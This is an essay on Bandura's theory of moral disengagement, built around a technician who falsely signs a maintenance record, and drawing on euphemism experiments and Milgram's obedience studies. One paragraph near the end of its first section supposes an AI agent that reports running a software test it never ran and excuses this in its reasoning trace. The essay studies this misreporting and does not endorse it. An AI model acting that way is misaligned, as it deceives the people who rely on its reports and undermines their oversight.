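# Moral disengagement: how people justify breaking rules, and whether AI systems' stated reasons show the same patterns

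## What moral disengagement is

Moral disengagement is a psychological process in which a person switches off their self-censure for a particular act while keeping the moral standards that condemn it. Self-censure is the guilt or self-reproach a person expects to feel for breaking those standards. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, described the main forms of the process in a 1973 book on aggression and settled on its present name around 1990. He wanted to know how ordinary, considerate people can do serious harm and still think well of themselves.

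In this invented example, an aircraft technician is preparing a small jet to fly a patient to a transplant hospital. The jet is due to leave in twenty minutes, but the technician still has to inspect a fuel-line fitting, which takes forty. He signs for the inspection without doing it. The jet leaves on time and, as far as he ever learns, lands safely. If a trainee asked him that evening whether technicians may sign for work they have not done, he would say no and mean it.

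By signing, he knowingly broke a rule that binds him. The Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 43.12* (2016) prohibits any intentionally false entry in a maintenance record that the regulations require. Aviation people call this "pencil whipping". According to Midwest Flyer's *Pencil Whipping Has No Business in Aviation*, the agency regards it as falsification and will readily revoke all of a person's certificates for it, and good intentions do not make it acceptable. The technician risks his career for a flight that is not his, and he breaks a standard he himself holds. Bandura's theory is an attempt to explain how he can do that without feeling like a dishonest man.

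### How self-regulation works

*Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes the system that normally stops people from acting against their standards. It has three functions: self-monitoring, judgment and self-reaction. The technician in the hangar would first notice that he is about to sign for an inspection nobody has made. He would then judge this against his standards and the circumstances. The next reader would take his signature to mean that someone did the work, and nobody did. Finally, he would react with self-respect if he left the line blank and with self-reproach if he signed.

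The reaction mostly prevents the act because people anticipate it. He foresees how he would feel on the drive home if he signed, so he puts the pen down. Bandura calls these self-administered rewards and punishments self-sanctions. Replying in the *American Journal of Psychology* to Dahl and Waltzer's critical review, *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* (2018), Bandura distinguishes a cognitive form (loss of self-regard), an affective form (guilt) and a behavioral form (harsh treatment of oneself, such as giving up pleasures). He considers self-contempt the worst punishment.

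People acquire the standards from direct teaching, from how others react to their conduct and from the example others set. Once acquired, the standards are fairly stable, but the self-reaction is much less so. According to Bandura and colleagues, self-reactions have no influence on conduct unless something activates them. The same person can therefore act honestly on Monday and dishonestly on Tuesday without changing any belief about honesty. In older accounts of conscience, by contrast, a superego or a set of principles internalized in childhood oversees conduct all the time.

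Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, observes that adolescents who often break the law do not necessarily hold different abstract values from those who do not, because nearly everyone is virtuous in the abstract. In his account, the two groups differ in how easily they stop censuring themselves in a concrete situation. Because this is a claim about how people apply their standards, asking only what those standards are will not test it.

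He also thinks that the change is usually gradual. People begin with acts that cause them tolerable discomfort, the discomfort fades with repetition, and they may not notice that they are changing. On this view, the technician would probably start with something smaller than a fuel line. He might record a time that is ten minutes off, feel bad about it, and feel less bad the next time. The theory allows for him to feel some discomfort when he signs for the fitting, as long as it is less than his own standards would lead one to expect and too little to stop him.

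Dahl and Waltzer dispute Bandura's account of why people act morally. They quote his 2016 book, where he argues that moral conduct is governed by the self-regard people invest in living up to their principles, rather than by the principles themselves. They take this to mean that people care about honesty and other people's welfare only as a way of keeping a good opinion of themselves. Against this, they cite research in which children and adults make careful moral judgments about hypothetical strangers, where their own self-image is hardly at stake, and small children who try to relieve another person's distress.

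This seems right, and the stronger readings of Bandura look too narrow, but the theory of disengagement can do without them. The technician may care directly about the crew who will rely on his signature, and he may also dread feeling like a liar. Either concern could stop him, but either could also fail to arise, depending on how he describes the situation to himself.

### Four points of failure, eight mechanisms

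The technician will censure himself only if he sees his act as the kind of thing his standards condemn, as his own doing, and as having effects that matter on people who count. Bandura therefore identifies four points where self-censure can fail: the act, the person's responsibility for it, its consequences and the victim. He groups eight mechanisms of disengagement under these points. The last column gives what the technician might tell himself, or a colleague who has seen the work card.

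| Point | Mechanism | What the person does | The technician's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a worthy purpose | "There's a patient on that aircraft, and getting them to surgery is what counts." |
| The act | Euphemistic labeling | Gives the act a harmless name | "I'm just closing out the paperwork." |
| The act | Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "There are shops that sign off whole inspections from the break room. This is one fitting." |
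| Responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | Treats an authority as the real author of the act | "The supervisor told me to have it out by six, whatever it took." |
| Responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over so many people that nobody owns it | "Four of us worked on this jet, and the pilot looks it over too." |
| Consequences | Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, shrinks or disbelieves the harm | "That fitting has never leaked. Nothing will come of it." |
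| The victim | Dehumanization | Denies the people affected their human qualities | "The auditors are robots. You feed them a signature and they go away." |
| The victim | Attribution of blame | Makes the people affected, or the circumstances, the cause | "Whoever put a forty-minute job in a twenty-minute slot asked for this." |

Bandura describes the mechanisms of moral disengagement one by one but expects them to operate together. A tired technician could use five of them while walking from the hangar to the parking lot.

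The three mechanisms at the first point in the table redescribe the act itself, which can replace guilt with pride. A technician who thinks he acted for the patient's sake, for example, may feel proud of what he did. The other mechanisms only remove a reason for guilt. If the supervisor is responsible, the technician has no reason to blame himself, but little reason to be proud either. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) argues that a high moral purpose lets people approve of themselves for conduct they would otherwise condemn, and that this makes the first group the most effective.

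Several of the sentences could be true. The supervisor may have given that order, and the fitting may never have leaked. A sentence, true or false, is an instance of moral disengagement if it keeps the technician from judging his own signature by a standard he would immediately apply to a colleague's. This makes the mechanisms hard to identify from words alone, because an honest person with a good reason might say the same thing.

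### Harming people and breaking rules

Bandura built the theory to explain harm. His 1999 paper has "inhumanities" in its title, and its cases include mass killings, arms dealing and the tobacco trade. The 2002 restatement is about harmful, destructive and inhumane conduct throughout. But the theory also covered some rule-breaking. The questionnaire that Bandura and colleagues gave to schoolchildren near Rome has 32 statements, four for each mechanism, and covers deception and theft as well as physical injury and verbal abuse. One of the statements, reproduced in lecture slides titled *Moral Disengagement*, is that small lies are okay because they do no real harm.

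Still, breaking a rule differs from harming someone, most obviously in its consequences. In the cases Bandura had in mind, someone suffers, and a perpetrator who plays the suffering down is wrong about the facts. Visible suffering is also one of the stronger restraints on conduct. Bandura cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Fewer volunteers obeyed to the end as the victim's pain became more evident. Someone who makes a false maintenance entry sees and hears no suffering. Harm is unlikely, and if it occurs, it may be weeks later and to strangers.

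The technician who expects no harm may be estimating correctly. Suppose the inspection finds a leak once in a thousand times. He is then right 999 times in a thousand that nothing will come of skipping it. But an operator whose technicians skip it a thousand times should expect about one aircraft to leave with a leaking fuel line, and nobody could tell from the records which one. The rule exists to limit the total number of leaks, which no single technician sees. If he is distorting anything, it is probably the question rather than the odds. He asks whether this flight will be all right, but the signature exists so that nobody has to rely on his guess. Signing is also a smaller wrong regardless of luck, because the entry misleads everyone who later reads it, even if the fitting is sound.

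The victim is hard to place in the scheme for a similar reason. The patient sometimes benefits from the violation. The people it wrongs are those who trust the record, and the technician may never have thought of them, in which case he has little need to dehumanize them. The mechanisms that concern the victim will therefore probably matter less in rule-breaking than in cruelty and be directed at whoever enforces the rule, as they are in the table.

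A more serious difference between cruelty and rule-breaking is that rules can be bad. Deliberate cruelty is wrong whether or not a rule forbids it, but much of what makes breaking a rule wrong depends on whether the rule is good and whether the people bound by it have reason to accept it. Suppose a technician knowingly ignores an order to hide defects from inspectors. He has broken a rule but violated none of his own standards, so he has no self-censure to switch off and is not morally disengaging. Bandura allows for such cases, noting that societies sometimes punish principled dissenters for doing what they believe is right, and that people living under the same rules interpret, enforce, circumvent or openly oppose them in different ways.

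A person can also disengage while obeying every rule in force, as when an official carries out a cruel order and regards it as someone else's doing. Bandura ends the 1999 paper with a remark by C. P. Snow, who thought that obedience had led people to commit more terrible crimes than rebellion ever had. Rule-breaking and moral disengagement therefore overlap only in part. The technician's case involves both because he breaks a rule that his own standards support.

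Real people in that overlap are hard to identify. Dahl and Waltzer interviewed college students about their own academic misconduct. Nearly all said that cheating is generally wrong, and all could recall cheating at least once. About half said they had not thought they were doing anything wrong at the time, and many were unsure what counted as misconduct. Among those who had known it was wrong, many mentioned too little time, the need for a good mark or the wish to help a friend. Dahl and Waltzer interpret this as people coping with unclear rules and competing concerns while still morally engaged. Someone who accepts Bandura's theory could interpret "I didn't think it counted" as an example of disengagement. Interviews held after the event cannot show which interpretation is right, because students may remember their reasons as better than they were. Dahl and Waltzer also call the findings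 preliminary.

In the technician's case, it is also unclear whether the thought of the patient led him to sign or whether he came up with it afterwards, on the drive home. If he made it up afterwards, training people to spot bad excuses would do little to prevent false signatures. His institution set the twenty-minute slot and may have taught him to talk about "closing out the paperwork". Companies and armed forces can supply both the pressure to break rules and a ready-made justification for doing so.

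AI systems now carry out tasks under rules and produce text about what they are doing. An AI agent might report running a software test that it never ran, and its reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before it answers or acts, might include a line about the deadline mattering more. That line would closely resemble the technician's first excuse. But Bandura explains the technician's excuse as a way to hold off guilt, and a researcher who reads the trace has only the words and the act. Researchers would need other evidence to determine whether anything in the system plays the role of guilt and whether the words helped produce the act.

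## Calling the act worthy, renaming it, or comparing it with something worse

How people judge an act depends on how it is described. The technician's standards condemn signing for an inspection that nobody did, but not getting a patient to surgery or closing out paperwork, though all three phrases describe the same signature. Moral justification, euphemistic labeling and advantageous comparison all rely on this. The person changes the description of the act, or what he compares it with, without changing the act or his standards.

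### Moral justification

Moral justification means presenting an act as serving a worthy end, so that it seems to meet one's own standards, which would otherwise condemn it. In Bandura's view, most people need to believe that a harmful act is right before they will do it.

Most acts serve several purposes, and the process starts with choosing one of them. The false signature gets the patient away on time, but it also spares the technician an argument with his supervisor and lets him go home. He focuses on the patient, calls what he is doing "getting them to surgery", and judges it under that name. Because he sincerely believes in helping sick people, he approves of the act and never considers the maintenance record.

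All of this can happen without him changing his mind about false entries. Bandura argues that an army likewise turns civilians into fighters by redefining killing as something like the defense of their country, without changing their personalities or moral standards. Both sides in a conflict tend to do this, he adds, and each feels morally superior to the other, so feeling righteous is poor evidence of being right.

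According to Bandura, the most powerful mechanisms are those that redescribe the act, because a worthy purpose can replace guilt with self-approval. The technician's self-regulation then pushes him to break the rule, because he expects to feel guilty for keeping it. If he leaves the line blank, the jet will be late and he will feel that he has let the patient down.

This reversal ought to show in behavior. Someone who merely feels no guilt will probably break the rule when it suits him, but someone who feels obliged to break it may do so even when it harms him, get better at it and teach it to trainees. Bandura describes functionaries who worked hard to become good at destructive tasks and took pride in the results.

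The ranking rests more on this reasoning than on measurement. In the study of schoolchildren near Rome, Bandura and colleagues found that moral justification and the vilification of victims seemed to contribute most to bad conduct, but the evidence is correlational. An experiment on bullying gives a better idea of when people claim a worthy purpose. *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* compared the same participants' responses across several versions of a bullying situation. Moral justification was highest when the victim was mean, about 0.7 higher in standardized units than in the other versions (a likable victim, a conforming group, a laughing audience), which is a large difference for this kind of research.

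Euphemistic labeling followed a different pattern in the same experiment: it was slightly higher, by 0.1 to 0.2 units, when the victim was likable or the audience laughed. Perhaps a bully can believe he is teaching a mean victim a lesson, and when he can't believe that, he calls the bullying a joke instead. If so, the strongest mechanism is available only when the situation offers a worthy purpose.

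### Noble cause corruption

People in some jobs always have a worthy cause they can cite for breaking rules. Noble cause corruption is rule-breaking by police officers or other officials who believe that it serves the good purpose of their office, such as convicting the guilty. In ordinary corruption, the official takes money or favors for himself. A detective who is certain that a man sells drugs might find a bag of them in an illegal search and testify that it was lying in plain view. He may earn nothing from the lie and think of himself as the only person who still cares about the neighborhood.

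Carl Klockars's essay *The Dirty Harry Problem* (1980) takes its name from a film in which a detective tortures a kidnapper to learn where he has hidden a girl. The detective's goal of saving her is clearly good, but he is mistaken in thinking torture will achieve it, because she is already dead. The torture also makes the evidence unusable, and the kidnapper goes free.

The rules on searches and testimony exist partly because officers are sometimes certain that innocent people are guilty. An officer who lies in court therefore cannot justify breaking those rules by saying he was certain. For the same reason, the technician's feeling that the fitting is sound cannot excuse him.

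### When the flight really is urgent

Still, what the technician said about the patient may be true and important. The surgeons may be waiting, and the patient may have only hours left and could die if the departure is late.

The technician lets the jet leave without the inspection and also records that the inspection took place. The urgency is a reason to let the jet leave but, on its face, not to falsify the record. He could leave the line blank and tell the pilot and the supervisor why. American flight rules contain a similar exception. A pilot in an in-flight emergency may break the rules as far as the emergency requires, but must give a truthful written account if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one.

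He presumably lies because a truthful entry might ground the jet. That means he expects the people responsible for releasing aircraft to refuse, and he is overruling them without telling them and without the agreement of the three other people on board.

In a harder case, nobody answers the phone, the patient will certainly die, and the pilot will not take off without a signature. Many people would then excuse the signature too. The technician's behavior the next morning is some evidence of which case he was in. If he signed for the patient's sake, that reason no longer applies once the jet has landed, and he can correct the entry and have someone inspect the fitting before the next flight. If he says nothing, he needs another explanation for his silence. This is only one indication, and more general ways of telling a sound exception from a rationalization need a separate discussion.

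### Cheating that benefits someone else

If a worthy purpose weakens self-censure, people should cheat more when someone else profits and think the cheating less wrong. Researchers have tested both predictions with small sums of money. In a typical experiment, participants do a task and are paid according to the scores they report themselves, so they can gain by exaggerating.

Scott Wiltermuth's *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (2011) describes four experiments in which participants were more likely to overstate their performance when they shared the proceeds with another person than when they kept everything, even if the other person was an anonymous stranger. In three of the experiments, they also considered overstating less unethical when the proceeds were shared. *Self-Serving Altruism?* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2013) reported that cheating increased with the number of people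 who benefited, and that people felt less guilty about gains that others shared. Both the increase in cheating and the drop in guilt are what one would expect from Bandura's account.

Research on dishonesty has an unusually poor record, however, which is a reason for caution about the second paper. Between 2021 and 2023, journals retracted four other papers that Francesca Gino co-wrote, one of them with Dan Ariely, after independent researchers found signs that someone had fabricated or altered data. Both deny fabricating anything. Neither *Self-Serving Altruism?* nor Wiltermuth's paper was among the four, but it is probably best to rely on Wiltermuth's for evidence of the effect and treat the other as unconfirmed.

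The retracted paper that Gino and Ariely co-wrote is relevant to the technician because it concerned signatures. It claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. The original team, working with others, had already failed to replicate this in 2020. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, which would fit Bandura's view that standards restrain conduct only when something activates them. A replication by many laboratories in 2018 did not find the effect. Neither result is reliable evidence for the theory.

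Even the findings that stand have a limitation, because the participants in Wiltermuth's experiments who split the money still gained by cheating. They might have wanted to help the stranger, or they might have used the stranger as an excuse to take money for themselves. Both count as moral justification in a loose sense, but only the second is clearly disengagement. Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy's *White Lies* (2012) separated the two motives by offering people lies with different payoffs. Some participants told a lie that cost them a little money and gave another person much more, so they could not have been using that person as an excuse for greed. Others refused to lie even when the lie would have paid both people.

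Those refusals suggest that, for some people, a good purpose evidently does not remove self-censure. The participants who lied at their own expense may have broken a standard they held and eased their guilt by thinking of the other person's gain. Or they may simply think that a generous lie in a game is acceptable, in which case they had no self-censure to switch off. The experiments record what people reported and sometimes how they felt about it, but neither measure shows what their standards were beforehand.

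### Euphemistic labeling

Euphemistic labeling means giving one's act a milder name that leaves out the feature one's standards condemn. The name can still be true. The technician really is closing out the paperwork, as he says, but he leaves out that the paperwork describes an inspection that never happened.

A person's standards apply to kinds of act, so he has to recognize what kind of act he is committing before he can judge it. The technician has a firm standard about false records but none about closing out paperwork. If he thinks of his act as closing out paperwork, he knows what he is doing but sees nothing to judge. Moral justification requires at least a brief argument with oneself about ends and means, whereas a good euphemism can keep the question of whether the act is wrong from coming up. That may be why people can use euphemisms for years without feeling that they are excusing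 anything. Even the trade's slang, "pencil whipping", is milder than the regulator's term, "falsification".

Bandura, drawing on a 1973 analysis by Richard Gambino, describes several ways people use language to make an act sound better. The most familiar is to use a sanitizing word. A government agency that fires an employee calls it a "career alternative enhancement", and a nuclear plant calls an explosion an "energetic disassembly". People can also leave out who acted, as in "The fitting got signed off", which doesn't mention the technician. A third way is to borrow the vocabulary of a respectable activity. The Watergate conspirators in Richard Nixon's administration called their criminal plan a "game plan" and themselves "team players". Similarly, a technician with some training in quality control could say that he was "sampling" the inspections, which is a legitimate method when somebody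 has designed the sample.

#### What the experiments measured

Bandura's laboratory evidence is a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues in which participants could physically assault another person. According to Bandura and colleagues, participants were much more aggressive when the assault had a sanitized label than when it was called aggression. Neither of Bandura's accounts of the experiment gives a figure for the difference.

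This evidence is valuable because Diener's group measured what people did, but it does not show why they did it. Bandura and colleagues concede that the early laboratory studies had no measure of moral disengagement, so researchers presumed that people excused themselves, rather than observing it. A competing explanation is that the label, which came from the experimenters, told participants something about the rules. A participant who hears the people in charge use a harmless word for the activity may conclude that it is allowed here and that the other person has agreed to it. He would then have learned something about the rules, possibly something true, and his self-censure would be working normally.

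Newer experiments are much larger, and they measure judgments. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2022) tested pairs of terms for the same thing, such as "torture" and "enhanced interrogation". According to *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021), the researchers recruited 1,906 United States residents for four studies and showed them short statements worded harshly or mildly. In one example, Emily works at either a slaughterhouse or a meat processing plant. In the first two studies, participants rated how far they agreed with the action and how true or deceptive the statement was. In the third, they rated the speaker. In the fourth, some also received factual details about the event.

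Participants viewed the actions more favorably when the statement used the mild term. But they regarded both versions as largely truthful, and they considered people who used either one far more trustworthy and moral than liars. Details about the event weakened the effect of the wording but did not remove it. Euphemism is therefore attractive to someone with something to hide. A technician who falsely tells a colleague that he inspected the fitting may be caught lying. If he says instead that he closed it out, he gets much of the benefit and can later point out that he never claimed anything false.

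The vocabularies of companies and professions also affect how outsiders judge an act. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports experiments on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants. Participants considered the offense less severe and were less inclined to punish the offender when the description used a euphemism. Having participants translate the euphemism back into plain language reduced the effect, but they still did not adjust their judgments enough.

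*Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool* reports an experiment that complicates the moral reading of these results. Across six scenarios about corporate social responsibility, different groups of participants read about a company's practice in euphemistic or plain terms. Euphemisms made unethical practices seem less unethical, and for most of the euphemisms people were less willing to sign a petition against the practice. But euphemisms also made ethical practices seem better. A pleasant word appears to make anything look somewhat better, so researchers do not need a special moral process to explain why euphemisms make wrongdoing seem less bad. The effect held even among participants who thought that firms are hypocrites.

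Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, studied when during reading euphemisms soften people's judgments. Thirty-eight people read 120 short vignettes word by word while the researchers recorded their brain activity, then rated each act from 0 (no violation) to 5 (severe violation). Forty vignettes named a violation directly, forty used a softer word, and forty described something innocent. Participants rated violations as significantly less severe when softer words described them. The direct words also produced a larger P600, a signal that appears roughly 500 to 1,000 milliseconds after a word and that researchers associate with revising one's interpretation. The N400, an earlier signal linked to fitting a word's meaning into its context, did not reliably differ. The team concludes that euphemisms mainly affect the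 late stage at which readers evaluate violations, not their initial detection.

The sample is small, and the results are harder to interpret because pairs such as "to lie" and "to conceal" do not describe the same act. In one vignette, a doctor asks a blood donor about his HIV status and the donor decides to conceal it, which could mean either lying or declining to answer. A reader who rates concealment as less serious could be responding correctly to a less serious act. The difference was also small in a separate pretest, in which fifty people rated the inappropriateness of the same material on a three-point scale. The direct versions averaged 2.14 and the softened ones 2.01.

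#### From observers to the person acting

In all of these newer experiments, people judge what somebody else did, whereas Bandura's theory is about people excusing themselves. Walker's participants were influenced more by the wording when they had less information. The technician has complete information, since he knows that the cover stayed on and the flashlight stayed in the drawer. His own euphemism should therefore work less well on him than on the next reader of the record. It will work better if he has signed so often that he no longer thinks about the details, or if everyone in the hangar uses the same phrase.

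Expertise may make people's moral judgments less sensitive to wording. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and people without legal training, who read plain or gruesome descriptions of harmful acts and rated the acts from 1 (entirely good) to 9 (entirely wrong). Gruesome language made the untrained participants judge the acts more harshly, but it made no detectable difference to the judges or attorneys, who classify acts for a living and may have learned to ignore such language. Technicians are also trained in what a signature means, but it is unclear how far the comparison applies to them, because the judges were rating strangers and had nothing to gain from a lenient answer.

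Some evidence concerns people's own acts. In *Talking in Euphemisms Can Chip Away at Your Sense of Morality*, an article for general readers, Niemi, Chakroff and Young (2017) conclude from their results that unethical behavior becomes easier when people perceive their own actions in indirect terms. They think indirect speech helps people evade blame from others and persuade themselves, and that the process need not be conscious. The theory needs evidence of this kind, but a short popular summary is weaker support than the large experiments on observers. The claim that euphemisms loosen a person's own restraint rests mostly on this article and Diener's old experiment.

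Other people's reactions may partly explain why people use mild terms. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, extended the earlier research to eight experiments with 4,828 participants, some of them about political language. One side speaks of expanding voting rights and the other of reducing election security, while a neutral speaker might say "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Partisans considered speakers who used their own side's terms more trustworthy and more moral than speakers who used the neutral description, and they thought badly of speakers who used the other side's terms. If the same thing happens in a hangar, a technician who says "falsifying" instead of "closing out" sounds like an accuser rather than a colleague, so he would have reason to use the mild term even if it did nothing for his conscience.

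#### Terms that only sound mild

Some mild terms are precise technical terms rather than euphemisms. In aircraft maintenance, "deferred" means that an approved procedure allows the operator to fly for a limited time with a certain item out of order, and that someone has recorded this where the next crew will see it. A passenger might find the word evasive, but a mechanic knows exactly what it means, including that the item does not work. It would be a euphemism if a technician used it for a fuel-line inspection that he had skipped but signed off as done, because no part of the technical meaning would then be true.

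One of Bandura's own examples shows how easily a correct technical term can be mistaken for a euphemism. He lists "involuntary conversion of a 727" as a sanitizing phrase for a plane crash. But in United States tax law, an involuntary conversion is the loss of property through destruction, theft or seizure for which the owner receives compensation. An accountant who enters the insurance payment for a destroyed aircraft under that heading has chosen the right term. An airline that used the phrase to tell the public about the crash would be hiding the event. The difference is whether the people reading the phrase would learn what happened.

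Searching text for soft words to find moral disengagement will therefore flag a lot of ordinary professional language. A better check is to replace the term with a plain description and ask whether the person would put that in writing. A mechanic would gladly write "An approved procedure lets us fly with this light broken, and we recorded it in the log," but the technician would not write "I signed for an inspection that I did not do."

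### Advantageous comparison

Advantageous comparison means making one's act look trivial or even good by comparing it with a worse one that has no bearing on whether the act is permissible. Bandura's definition does not include the condition that the worse act be irrelevant, but without it every comparison that favors a person would count as disengagement, including honest ones.

The technician says that some shops sign off whole inspections from the break room. Whether he did the work he signed for is a yes-or-no question, but comparing himself with those shops turns it into a question of degree, on which he does well. This mechanism differs from moral justification because he still concedes that he did something wrong, though the comparison makes it seem too small to feel bad about.

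The technician can choose whom he compares himself with, and that choice decides the result. Among thousands of technicians, somebody will always be worse. But a colleague on the night shift did the full forty minutes last month, called the hospital about the delay and took the complaint. Comparing himself with her would be just as accurate, and he would feel ashamed. Bandura finds the same selective comparison in politics, where supporters of a lawless politician point to his rivals' past offenses. Those offenses may be real, but they do not bear on whether this politician broke the law.

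Thomas Gilovich showed in 1981 that an arbitrary comparison can influence a decision. As Bandura reports the experiment, participants said how the United States should respond when a totalitarian country threatened a small nation. They favored more intervention if the researcher likened the crisis to Munich, where the European powers gave in to Hitler, than if he likened it to Vietnam. The participants were recommending a policy rather than excusing their own conduct, so this is indirect evidence for Bandura's mechanism. It does show that people can reason from a comparison they are given without asking whether it fits.

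Comparisons with things that have not happened are the hardest to check. Bandura notes that apologists minimized the destruction in Vietnam by portraying the intervention as saving people from Communist enslavement, which was a prediction. In his account, people making this kind of argument usually start by judging the nonviolent options ineffective and ruling them out. They then compare the violent option with the threat they anticipate and conclude that it will prevent more suffering than it causes. Many find the conclusion convincing because they are comparing only two options.

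#### When comparing harms is the right method

Comparing harms is nevertheless often the right thing to do. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two patients has to ask who will suffer more without the bed. Rules about proportionate force require the same kind of comparison. Such a comparison is sound when the person could actually bring about either outcome and no option has been left out.

The technician could make a comparison of this sort. Suppose again that the inspection finds a leak once in a thousand times, that one leak in twenty brings the aircraft down, and that four people are on board. Skipping the inspection then adds 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 4 = 0.0002 expected deaths. If the delay raises the patient's chance of dying by one percentage point, waiting adds 0.01, which is fifty times as many. On these figures the jet should leave without the inspection, and a technician who argued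 for that openly would be reasoning well.

But he would be relying on invented figures, as people in a hurry usually do. If the fitting leaks once in a hundred times and one leak in four is fatal, skipping the inspection leads to 1/100 × 1/4 × 4 = 0.01 expected deaths, and the advantage disappears. Few people can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand by feel. Bandura warns that long-term calculations of harms and benefits are often suspect for this reason, and that preferring one option tends to bias people's estimates of how serious the threat is. The technician wants the jet to leave and to go home, so his errors will probably favor skipping the inspection.

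He has also narrowed his options, in the way Bandura describes, to signing or letting the patient die. He could have told the pilot, or asked whether the hospital could wait, whether another aircraft was available, or whether a second technician could halve the inspection time. Several of these would have kept most of the benefit to the patient without a false record. The shops that sign from the break room are irrelevant, because nobody in the hangar was proposing to do what they do.

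## Disowning responsibility, the harm or the victim

A technician who admits that he signed for work nobody did can no longer describe the act in kinder terms. He can still avoid blaming himself if he thinks that the decision was really someone else's, that no harm will come of it, or that the people affected deserve no better. Most of the classic experiments concern responsibility, but playing down the harm probably matters more in everyday rule-breaking.

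### Displacement and diffusion of responsibility

Displacement of responsibility means treating one's own act as the act of someone in authority. Diffusion of responsibility means spreading the act across a group until nobody in it feels that it is theirs. If a colleague asks who is responsible for the false entry, a technician who displaces responsibility will name his supervisor, while one who diffuses it will name nobody and might say that this is how the shift works.

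Diffusion and displacement of responsibility call for different remedies. Requiring one named person to sign makes diffusion harder, which is partly why maintenance records carry individual signatures. It does little against displacement, because someone who thinks he is only carrying out an order can sign the entry and still consider his supervisor responsible for it.

Bandura describes three ways responsibility gets diffused. The first is division of labor. If one mechanic opens the panel, another is supposed to inspect the fitting and a third fills in the card, the third mechanic's job seems harmless by itself. Bandura thinks that once work becomes routine, people focus on doing their own part efficiently and stop asking about the whole. The second is group decision-making. A crew might agree at a meeting that fuel-line checks can wait when time is short, and each member can remember only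 going along. The third is group action. If everyone in the hangar signs for inspections they skipped, each can blame an eventual leak on someone else's signature.

Diffusion of responsibility can also weaken the safeguards people cite to justify it. The technician says that four people worked on the jet and that the pilot looks it over too. Suppose three people check the same part independently and each catches 90 percent of faults. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of them, or one in a thousand. If each relaxes because of the other two and catches only half, they miss one in eight, which is more than one careful checker would miss alone. Each is right that two others are checking, but those checks are less reliable because everyone counts on the others.

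### Milgram's obedience experiments

The best-known evidence on displacement comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. According to W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook account, he first wanted a control group to show how willing people were to give shocks when no one else set an example. So many were willing that he changed his research plan.

The participants had answered a newspaper advertisement for a study of learning. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher". The "learner", who was strapped into a chair, was a friendly middle-aged man working with Milgram. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give a stronger shock, in steps from 15 to 450 volts, though the learner did not actually receive any shocks. Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment* reports that in the basic version, 65 percent of participants went to 450 volts, even after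 the learner had pounded on the wall and fallen silent.

Milgram then changed the situation, usually with 40 new participants each time. His 1974 book gives these shares of people who went to the end:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch while the participant does a side task | 92.5% |
| The experimenter gives the orders in the room | 65% |
| The experimenter gives the orders by telephone | about 21% |
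| An apparently ordinary volunteer gives the orders | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 0% |

Milgram argued that people who accept an authority come to see themselves as its instrument and stop feeling responsible for what they do. Bandura's displacement is essentially the same idea. One participant asked who would take responsibility if something happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would, and the participant continued. The version with the side task looks more like diffusion through divided labor. Similarly, when Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann repeated the experiment in Australia in 1974, people who only passed on the orders went to the end about twice as often as people who pressed the switch.

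The table shows how often people obeyed, but not whether they felt less responsible. Milgram asked some participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the shocks among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had refused to go on assigned 48 percent to themselves, 39 percent to the experimenter and 13 percent to the learner. Those who had obeyed assigned 36 percent to themselves, 38 percent to the experimenter and 25 percent to the learner. So those who obeyed held the experimenter no more responsible than the others did, but held themselves less responsible and the learner more. This looks more like blaming the victim than displacement, although people who have just given the shocks may describe their feelings inaccurately.

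Milgram's results also call for caution for other reasons. Researchers who later studied the Yale archive found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than Milgram had reported. Some participants doubted that the shocks were real, so they had less harm to feel responsible for.

### The objection that participants believed in the science

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram misread his own results. In their view, the participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his research, believed that science was worth some unpleasantness, and wanted to help. Haslam and Reicher call this "engaged followership", and they don't think the participants were handing off responsibility to anyone.

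Part of their case rests on the four phrases the experimenter used to urge reluctant participants on. These ranged from "Please continue" and "The experiment requires that you continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Only the last is plainly an order, and Jerry Burger, who repeated part of the experiment in 2009, found that nobody who heard it went on. If people obey because they feel commanded, the clearest command should work best.

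The finding is weaker than it looks, because the experimenter used the last phrase only on people who had already resisted the other three. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore ran a milder experiment in 2014, in which each participant heard just one of the phrases while choosing negative words for increasingly likable groups of people. Participants persisted longer the more the phrase appealed to the goals of science, and gave up sooner the more it sounded like an order. This design avoids the selection problem, but insulting a pleasant group on a screen is very different from shocking a man who is begging to be let out.

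Haslam and Reicher also found many comments in the Yale archive from former participants who said they were glad to have contributed to research. By then Milgram had told them that the shocks were fake and the study was important, so the comments are poor evidence of what they were thinking during the experiment.

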